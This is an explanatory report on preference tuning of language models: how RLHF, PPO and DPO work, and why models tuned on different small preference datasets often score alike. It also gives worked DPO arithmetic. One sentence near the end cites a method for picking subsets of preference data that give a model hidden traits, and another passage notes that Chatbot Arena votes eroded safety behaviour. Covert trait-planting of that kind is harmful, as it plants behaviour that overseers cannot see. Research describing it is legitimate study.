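# Why different small preference datasets often produce nearly identical models

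## What is preference tuning, and what goes into it?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect many preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They then adjust the model to give more probability to responses like the chosen ones. Most chat assistants go through this stage, which is often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Despite the name, in many public datasets language models write the responses and do much of the marking.

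### One question, three stages

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish everything they train on, which makes its Olmo 3 models convenient examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage and its data. This section uses the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and an invented question from a user: "Should my city ban cars from its centre?"

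In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over about 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it crawled from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the car question, it might produce an answer, but it might also produce six more questions, as in a council survey, or the opening of a newspaper column, because all of these follow such sentences on the web. The training text contains the arguments for and against many times, but nothing has yet favoured one way of replying. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining task as selection. For example, a model should know of a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception half of the time.

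In practice, the boundary of this stage is a little blurred. Olmo 3 gets a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data in it, so even this base model has been trained on examples of assistant behavior.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct uses about 2.15 million prompts for this stage, one of which could be the car question with a decent answer. After SFT, the model reliably answers in a chat format. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, though, a demonstration doesn't show which parts of it distinguish it from another acceptable answer.

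Preference tuning supplies that comparison. Suppose the SFT model writes two replies to the car question. Reply A runs to three sentences: yes, cars make centres dirty and dangerous, start with weekends. Reply B has headings for air quality, trade and disabled access, sets out what each side argues, and suggests a trial period. A rater picks B. Training then raises the odds of B relative to A, and does the same for every other pair; Olmo 3 Instruct uses 259,922 prompts here. (A last round of reinforcement learning on maths, code and chat prompts follows, which is a separate matter.)

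The rater may have preferred B because it is longer, because it is better laid out, or because it takes no side on the ban, which A supports. Raschka notes that when one response beats the other in several respects at once, the model gets no information about which difference caused the preference. Even if the rater cared only about fairness to both sides, the model may still learn to use more headings.

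### Two ways to learn from a pair

The older method trains a second model first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked four to nine model responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response.

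A reward model is useful because it can score responses that nobody has rated, but its scores are only a guess at what one group of raters would pick. For this reason, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) use the term "reward models of preference" in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, and warn against treating these models as an accurate representation of human values.

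Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then does the tuning. The model writes a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the answer more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. Without a limit, this procedure can change the model too abruptly. In PPO, once an update has shifted an answer's probability by more than a set fraction, shifting it further brings no gain. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this limit, called "clipping", and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still characterises PPO by this constraint on how much the model can change in a single update.

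Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits this total change. It is named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and compare the tuned model with it throughout training. If the tuned model makes an answer far more probable than the reference model does, the penalty lowers the reward, so the answer must score well enough to outweigh the penalty.

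Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from over-exploiting the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on. A model that starts producing different text may get high scores for poor answers, or end up giving one high-scoring answer every time. If headings happened to go with high scores in the car example, an unpenalised model might put headings even on a reply about the time in Lagos.

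Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains on the stored pairs without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. For each reply in a pair, it compares the probability under the tuned model with the probability under the reference model. Training then raises this ratio for reply B relative to reply A. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Because the comparison always includes the reference model, DPO also anchors the tuned model to it. DPO pursues the same goal as reward maximisation with a KL penalty, but with less computation. Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3.

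### Who writes the responses, and who judges them

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that every example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, but nearly everything else varies between datasets. Four datasets matter most for explaining why tuned models resemble each other.

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") comes from Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the worse one.

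*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to judge answers. Four models answer each prompt, and GPT-4 scores every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Most users train on a smaller version with one pair per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the top-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and one of the other three, drawn at random, becomes the rejected one.

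In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to capture disagreement. They invited people from many countries to talk to models about their values or about something controversial where they live, and to rate the replies on a sliding scale. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. They told the models to keep replies within 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings.

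*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) builds the dataset of the same name by selecting roughly a fifth of the pairs in seven public datasets, which together contain about 378,000. Maths problems make up half of the resulting dataset's largest component.

| Dataset | Who writes the responses | Who judges them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons |
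| UltraFeedback | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 possible pairs |
| PRISM | 21 models | 1,500 people, born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated responses |
| Skywork-Reward | Mostly Llama models | Mostly another reward model | 81,973 pairs |

Some pairs have no judge. For a large part of the Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, and assumed that the larger model's response was better. They also added pairs judged by a GPT model. When they switched to newer models to write these responses, the data was no better than their older dataset. They think both responses had become too good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected. They fixed this by making sure that weak models wrote some of the responses and by always using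 the worst response as the rejected one.

Human labels are noisy. Anthropic let its workers use their own idea of "helpful", and Bai and colleagues found that they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. But when Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30 percent of the pairs in four datasets, the reward models they trained still reached between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. The noise lowered the models' confidence in their rankings but did not reverse them. Random swaps are a mild test, however, because disagreement that comes from different values would shift the labels in a consistent direction and might not cancel out.

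### How small is "small"?

In this report, a small preference dataset has between a few hundred and some tens of thousands of pairs. Skywork-Reward is near the top of that range, but its makers present it as lightweight, and it is far smaller than the data used for some other reward models. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 (2023) on about 2.9 million comparisons, and the successor models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) were trained on 26 million pairs.

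Preference datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data. *Skywork-Reward* reports averages of 96 tokens per prompt and 527 per response, so its 82,000 pairs contain about 94 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 63,000 times larger than that, and around half a million times larger than a dataset of 10,000 such pairs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, which is still under one percent of the 5.93 trillion in pretraining. These proportions give some initial support to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later tuning mainly selects a format and style.

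Token counts are still a poor measure of influence. Pretraining text pushes a model in many directions, while thousands of preference pairs can all push it in the same one, and they come last in training. Adding more pairs doesn't reliably improve results. On a benchmark for reward models, Shen and colleagues got better results from 10,000 examples of a safety dataset than from 140,000 examples of HH-RLHF, and concluded that composition may matter more than scale. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on two of their tests rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell.

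### Four meanings of "behaviour"

Whether two tuned models behave alike depends on what one looks at, and researchers look at different things.

Many studies compare benchmark scores, such as the share of maths problems or exam questions that a model gets right. Others compare writing style, including length, layout, tone and the amount of hedging. The two kinds of comparison can lead to different conclusions. In Olmo 3's raw data, the chosen responses tended to be much longer than the rejected ones, and models learned to write longer responses. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat data to keep the two lengths close. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and did worse on maths tests, but the team almost always preferred it when they tried it out.

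Stance is the position a response takes on a contested question (support, neutral or oppose). Two models could answer the car question with the same headings, length and politeness, yet one could recommend the ban while the other advises against it. Neither a coding benchmark nor a measure of style would detect this difference.

Another aspect of a model's behavior is what it does in new situations, where its tuning data offer no close precedent. These might include dealing with a hostile user or using a tool that can delete files. Bai and colleagues compared models tuned only on helpfulness comparisons with models tuned on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both kinds were very helpful with ordinary requests, but the helpfulness-only models produced harmful replies far more readily when people tried to provoke them. Testing only everyday tasks could have made the models look nearly identical.

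Preference datasets differ in their topics, in who or what wrote the responses, and in who or what chose between them. Yet models tuned on small preference datasets often turn out nearly the same, at least by some of these measures. The puzzle is why this happens, and what is different about the small datasets that do change a model.

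## How similar are models tuned on different preference datasets?

Even two models tuned on the same dataset differ slightly if their training runs use different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and, in PPO, which answers the model writes. Any difference between models tuned on different datasets should therefore be compared with the variation between seeds. Suppose that five runs on one dataset, each with a different seed, give average scores between 56 and 58. A score of 57.5 from a second dataset would give no reason to think that the data made a difference, whereas a score of 62 probably would.

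### How large is the noise?

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, and the main comparisons of preference datasets do little to measure seed variation. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned one model on each of 14 datasets and gave a single score for each dataset on each kind of test. A model tuned on UltraFeedback with PPO averages 62.2 in one of their tables and 61.7 in another, although they describe the set-up as the same. If the gap comes from run-to-run variation, a half-point difference between two datasets isn't evidence that one is better. One pair of scores can't show how large the variation gets, though.

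*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tuned two newer models on five datasets, and its main results also give one score per dataset and test. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tuned two models on labels derived from different written principles, using the same seeds for both. Using the same seeds makes the comparison more controlled, but it doesn't measure the noise. The two runs still diverge once the labels differ, and another shared seed might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

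*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to providing a baseline, because it repeated its comparisons on seven models. Noise alone would be unlikely to push most of the models in the same direction.

In an appendix, Ali and colleagues report how each of their tuned models scored on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as maths, science and history. They had tuned the models on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, which had nothing to do with such knowledge. The tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 54.2 and 57.6 percent, close to the original's 56.9. The versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also started at 56.9, ranged from 51.4 to 61.4. With 1,000 questions, sampling error can shift a score by about three points either way, which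 doesn't account for a range of ten. The rest might come from the data, the seed or a change in how the model formats its answers. Separating these explanations would require a baseline of repeated runs on the same data.

### Average scores bunch together

Ivison and colleagues started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2. The scores are therefore dated, but the experiment is still unusually broad. The team used the same DPO recipe to train one copy of the model on each of 14 datasets, which range from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs. The preferences came from crowdworkers, upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, visitors to a site for comparing chatbots, GPT-4, and a collection of right and wrong maths solutions. Two of the datasets are versions of UltraFeedback that differ in how they turn GPT-4's scores into pairs. The team then tested each model on 11 benchmarks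 in six categories.

| Category | Before preference tuning | After, all 14 datasets | After, the six datasets under 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 54.7–55.7 | 55.2–55.5 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0–50.9 | 46.4–49.7 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 37.7–46.6 | 43.3–46.6 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.7–69.3 | 54.7–60.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1–93.1 | 89.5–92.5 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 43.4–52.8 | 43.4–46.3 |
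| Average | 56.8 | 51.5–61.0 | 56.2–58.0 |

The right-hand column is the best evidence that models tuned on small datasets are similar. The six averages lie within 1.8 points of one another, although one dataset contains only maths solutions and the others are more general. The source of the judgments doesn't seem to matter much either. AlpacaFarm, one of the general datasets, has a version with human judgments and a version with GPT-4 judgments. The models tuned on them differ by at most 1.8 points in any category, even though the GPT-4 version has twice as many pairs.

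These six models also stayed close to their common starting point, which averaged 56.8. They are alike mainly because tuning didn't change any of them much. This is a weaker kind of similarity than convergence, in which different datasets would change a model a lot and still produce nearly the same result.

However, there is some evidence that different preference datasets change models in the same direction. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 14 datasets raised truthfulness and 13 raised instruction following, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 12 points. Djuhera and colleagues found something similar when they gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) the same SFT, then tuned each model separately on five preference datasets. TuluDPO and ORPO are general mixtures, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer concentrate on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs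 contains only programming tasks. All five raised both models' scores on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions), two maths tests and HumanEval, a programming test.

The programming dataset produced the oddest of these gains. It raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2, while TuluDPO, the best general dataset, raised it to 56.8. Pairs of computer programs presumably don't teach a model much about popular misconceptions, so the gain must come from something that code pairs and general chat pairs have in common, or from noise.

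Djuhera and colleagues averaged each model's scores across all 14 of their tests. The tuned Llama models averaged from 50.2 to 54.0, compared with 50.1 for the starting model, and the tuned Qwen models averaged from 57.0 to 59.6, compared with 56.6. Within each family, the averages are fairly close to each other, and the lowest are barely above the starting model's.

Some of this similarity may reflect similarity between the datasets, even though they have different names and makers. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts by type, and requests for information made up between 37 and 51 percent of each of the four datasets that aren't limited to code. They also scored every response with a separate reward model, which agreed with the marked choice in roughly 70 to 80 percent of the pairs in each of these four datasets. A single reward model could therefore predict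 most of the choices in all four, although the mixture of preference datasets it was trained on may have included some of the same pairs.

### Particular skills come apart

Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on individual benchmarks. The Llama models tuned on HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs have nearly identical overall scores (50.4 and 50.2). But the HelpSteer model solved 59 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, while the code model solved 71 percent. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the HelpSteer model led by 54.5 to 45.1.

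The next table gives the lowest and highest scores that Djuhera and colleagues' five datasets produced on some of the tests.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.3 | 60.0–63.5 | 72.4 | 72.4–73.3 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 55.0 | 45.1–57.9 | 59.2 | 59.6–60.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 47.4–56.8 | 51.6 | 52.1–54.5 |
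| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.5 | 69.9–80.4 | 68.1 | 70.2–78.0 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 12.1 | 14.9–22.7 | 36.2 | 36.3–43.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.9 | 59.2–70.7 | 72.7 | 76.1–84.5 |

Scores for instruction following, maths and programming vary across datasets by roughly 7 to 12 points on both models. Truthfulness varies by nine points on Llama but only two on Qwen. The contrast is even sharper on the science questions, where training on the code dataset lowered Llama's score by ten points and did not lower Qwen's. The data and training settings were the same, so how much the choice of dataset matters depends partly on the model being tuned.

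Ivison and colleagues found the widest gap in truthfulness, with models scoring from 54.7 to 69.3. Dataset size explains part of the gap. The model tuned on 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs scored 67.4, but when the team cut that dataset to 60,908 pairs to match UltraFeedback, the score fell to 56.2, slightly below the starting model's score. HH-RLHF, cut to the same size, fell from 65.6 to 60.0. Content also matters, since at equal size UltraFeedback gave 69.3, about 13 points more than Stack Exchange.

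The full UltraFeedback dataset produced the best of the 14 models, but its smaller subsets did not stand out. Ivison and colleagues made three subsets of 10,000 pairs, with responses from strong, middling or weak models. Truthfulness dropped to between 58.9 and 60.6. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, about the same as for the six small datasets, whose sources have little to do with UltraFeedback.

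Small datasets may produce similar models partly because they provide less training. Ivison and colleagues went through each dataset three times, so a model trained on 10,000 pairs received about a sixth as many updates as one trained on 60,908. If they had repeated the small datasets until the number of updates was equal, the resulting models might have differed more from each other. But the models might also have started to memorise the examples, so that comparison would be confounded too.

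The models differ most clearly in safety. For 12 of the 14 datasets, the safety score stayed between 89.5 and 93.1. The other two datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors talk to two models and vote for one. The 2023 collection has 20,465 pairs, barely more than the largest of the six small datasets, and it lowered the score from 91.8 to 67.3. The 2024 collection, with 34,269 pairs, lowered it to 58.1. Both models became much better at following instructions, and the 2023 model's average score fell by only two points.

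Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's visitors generally preferred more toxic responses. Visitors may instead have just disliked refusals. That would also have lowered the safety score, which combines a toxicity test with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The training method also affects the score, which was 79.4 when the same 2023 votes were used with PPO instead of DPO. Both scores are still far below those for every other dataset, and no plausible amount of seed variation would explain a drop of 24 points.

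### Changing the principles

Public datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of anyone's values. Huang and colleagues changed only the principles behind the labels. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges pairs of responses using a constitution, a list of written principles such as "Choose the response that is most friendly".

One model followed the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. The other followed a constitution based on rules for a chatbot that 1,002 US adults proposed and voted on, casting 38,252 votes. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining, the human data on helpfulness and the prompts.

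The team chose the public's principles with a method that favoured consensus. Voters fell into two clusters of opinion, and the team scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the two clusters. A statement supported by 90 percent of one cluster and 80 percent of the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so statements that divided the public were excluded. The team also kept the number of distinct ideas equal to that in Anthropic's constitution, and estimated that about half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The experiment therefore compared two fairly similar sets of values.

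The resulting models scored almost the same on tests of ability, with 72.3 and 72.4 percent on MMLU and 85.6 and 85.2 percent on a set of school maths problems. Human raters who chatted with pairs of models found the two about equally helpful. Their judgments of harm produced a gap of 22 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess, which means one model would win about 53 percent of the time. This gap was only just statistically significant. The paper labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

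The models did differ in social bias, which Huang and colleagues measured with BBQ, a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The model with the public constitution had lower bias scores in all nine categories. These results all come from one pair of training runs, so they aren't nine independent confirmations. But the gap was comparatively large for disability, and the public constitution has a principle about accommodating people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacks. This makes it more likely that the principles caused at least that part of the difference.

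The models differed little in their political opinions. Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, which the researchers attribute to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion. So the public's principles seem to have made the model give fewer political opinions without moving it to the left or right.

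In conversation, however, the public model sometimes answered more openly than the model with Anthropic's constitution. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer. Two models with the same exam results can therefore respond to a user quite differently. The team designed such prompts to bring out contrasts, so they don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

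### Changing the raters

Ali and colleagues compared models tuned on different groups' ratings of the same material. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The team then used DPO to tune separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from each group in a comparison. The study had only 138 Black participants, so the comparison by ethnicity could use at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group.

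A GPT model scored the tuned models' answers, and the team pooled the results across the seven starting models. Emotional awareness was a yes-or-no judgment. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on it than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, which means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's.

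All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the effect of tuning. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's models. Technical decisions also mattered at least as much as the raters' identity. When the team reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. When they kept only the responses on which all raters agreed, which also left less data, it shrank to 0.039.

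Disagreement within the groups may help explain the small effects. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For toxicity, agreement within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44. Because conservatives agreed so little with each other, as did women, the average difference between one group's dataset and another's could only be modest.

Differences between rater groups also appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. But tuning on ratings of one quality did affect others. Tuning on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, while tuning on ratings of emotional awareness itself raised it by 0.083, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

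The size of the demographic effects is uncertain for two reasons. First, the GPT model's scores agreed with two human experts' scores 85 percent of the time, on a sample of only 50 responses, so a bias in the scoring could distort differences this small. Second, using seven models partly protects against seed variation, but all seven learned from the same participants. A different group of 138 Black participants might have given ratings that produced a larger gap or no gap.

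### Which version of the claim holds up?

The evidence suggests that tuning one SFT model with the same recipe on different general-purpose datasets of up to about 20,000 pairs usually produces models whose average benchmark scores are within about two points of each other. Those scores are often close to the original model's, and factual knowledge changes even less. The cleanest evidence comes from a single model built on Llama 2, and without a proper seed baseline, it's unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the datasets rather than the random seed.

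Models tuned on different preference datasets can behave differently. Tuning on a programming dataset makes a model better at programming, and tuning on about 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena undid much of a model's safety training. The raters' demographics also affect a model's answers, but in Ali and colleagues' experiment the effect was only a few answers in a hundred. Deliberate selection may have stronger effects, since *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method for picking subsets of ordinary preference data that give a model hidden traits.

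Two models can both get 55 percent of an exam right and still give different answers to many of the questions. Such scores also don't measure stance, so they don't show how far the models would agree on contested questions like the car ban.

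## How far can the training objective move a model?

Models tuned on small datasets tend to stay close to the model they started from. The KL penalty is a likely reason, because it penalizes any departure from the reference model. How much it can explain depends on its size relative to the rewards.

### From raters' choices to a tuned model

Preference tuning needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

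P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred. A difference of 0.2 gives the response with the higher reward a 55 percent chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent, and a difference of 5 gives it more than 99 percent. Only the difference matters, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best tuned model. If both replies in a pair are equally polite, the pair doesn't train the model to be more polite.

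Tuning then looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The solution is

π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. At the best point, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so r(x,y) − β log[π_new(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] must be the same for every response. Solving for π_new gives the formula.

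For any two responses, Z(x) drops out:

log[π_new(y₁|x)/π_new(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β

The log-odds between two responses shift by their reward difference divided by β. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. If y₁ starts out a thousand times less likely than y₂, its reward must be 6.9β higher for the two to become equally likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a response with zero probability under the reference model can never gain any.

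PPO approaches this solution by generating and scoring answers. DPO gets there by turning the formula round, so that the reward is written in terms of the two models:

r(x,y) = β log[π_new(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability that a rater picks the chosen response y_w over the rejected response y_l, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

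loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each β log[π/π_ref] term is called an implicit reward. At the start of training the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

### Two datasets with opposite politics

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model answers questions like the one about the car ban with headings and sections 30 percent of the time, and supports the policy 80 percent of the time, independently of the format. Datasets A and B both reward structure by 2, but A also rewards support and B rewards opposition, each by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards mean that 88 percent of raters in both groups prefer a structured answer, and 55 percent prefer their own group's side of the argument.

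The reference model gives a structured answer with probability 30 percent, which is odds of 0.43. Both datasets multiply these odds by e², or 7.4, which raises the probability to 76 percent. The odds of support start at 4, or 80 percent. Dataset A multiplies them by 1.22, which raises support to 83 percent, and dataset B divides them by 1.22, which lowers it to 77 percent.

| Setting | Structured answers | Support after A | Support after B |
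|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Stance reward 0.2, β = 1 | 76% | 83% | 77% |
| Stance reward 2, β = 1 | 76% | 97% | 35% |
| Stance reward 2, β = 4 | 41% | 87% | 71% |
| Stance reward 0.2, β = 0.1 | almost 100% | 97% | 35% |

In the second row, the two models look nearly the same. Both have changed a lot in format and little in stance, and the model tuned on B still usually supports a policy that most of B's raters opposed. The models diverge when the stance reward is as large as the structure reward, and a penalty four times as strong removes most of the difference.

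The last row is a problem for any explanation that relies on the penalty alone. A β of 1 simplifies the arithmetic but is much higher than usual. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put common values between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, a 55–45 split among raters is enough to turn a model that supports the policy into one that mostly opposes it. A four-to-one majority would cancel million-to-one odds in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that weak penalties tend to concentrate the target on a few responses.

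When labels are unanimous, the formula has no finite solution. *SLIME* (2026) recounts that Azar and colleagues showed in 2023 that DPO then pushes the implicit reward towards infinity, regardless of the KL constraint. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so each pair taken separately looks unanimous. The model still moves only a limited distance because other pairs may push it in the opposite direction and because training stops.

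The training objective permits very large changes to a model. If models tuned on different small datasets are alike, the more likely reasons are that training stops long before the optimum and that the datasets push them in similar directions.

Papers define β in opposite ways. For Rafailov and colleagues, a larger β ties the model more closely to the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines β as one divided by the strength of the penalty, so a larger β should loosen the tie, but it then divides the reward by β, as Rafailov and colleagues do, which has the opposite effect. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), β measures how expert the rater is. The safest check is to look at the solution. If the reward is divided by β, a larger β means less movement.

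### What the gradient learns from

A DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, so its effects on whatever the two have in common largely cancel out. Each pair's update is weighted by σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the chosen response), a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for pairs the model ranks wrongly.

At the start every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the first updates follow the majority. If 100 pairs from dataset A differ only in structure, and the structured answer wins in 88 and loses in 12, the net push toward structure is 76. Among 100 pairs that differ only in stance, support wins 55 and loses 45, a net push of 10. Structure therefore gets more than seven times the push from the first step, and changing β scales both pushes equally. Short runs on A and B would produce similar models even at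 a β of 0.1, where fully trained models would be very different.

A pair's weight in the update reflects the model's error, not how much the raters cared. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs. In one, the better option is worth 10 more, and the model is undecided. In the other, the options are worth nearly the same, but the model gives the correct order a probability of only 8 percent. The second pair gets the larger update, with a weight of 0.92 against 0.5. A rater who feels strongly about the car ban and mildly about headings gives both the same kind of label.

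"Wrong" here also means wrong relative to the reference model. Yuan and colleagues give an example of what they call "premature satisfaction", with β at 1. In the reference model, the log-probability of the rejected response is 3 higher than that of the chosen one, and training has reduced this gap to 1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, but because the gap is 2 smaller than in the reference model, the weight has already dropped to 0.12.

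HyPO modifies DPO to treat the reference model as neutral whenever it prefers the rejected response. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned on UltraFeedback had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3 percent with DPO and 34.7 percent with HyPO. The full method also includes a better reference model and a wider target margin, and the change to the objective accounts for only about half of the average gain. Even so, the same preference pairs moved the model noticeably further when the objective tied it less closely to the reference model.

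The loss also doesn't determine how each of the two probabilities changes, since it depends only on the gap between their ratios. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that both can fall, in which case the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the implicit reward of the chosen responses stopped growing late in training while that of the rejected ones dropped sharply. The pairs don't specify where the lost probability should go, so this presumably depends a good deal on which responses the model already gave high probability.

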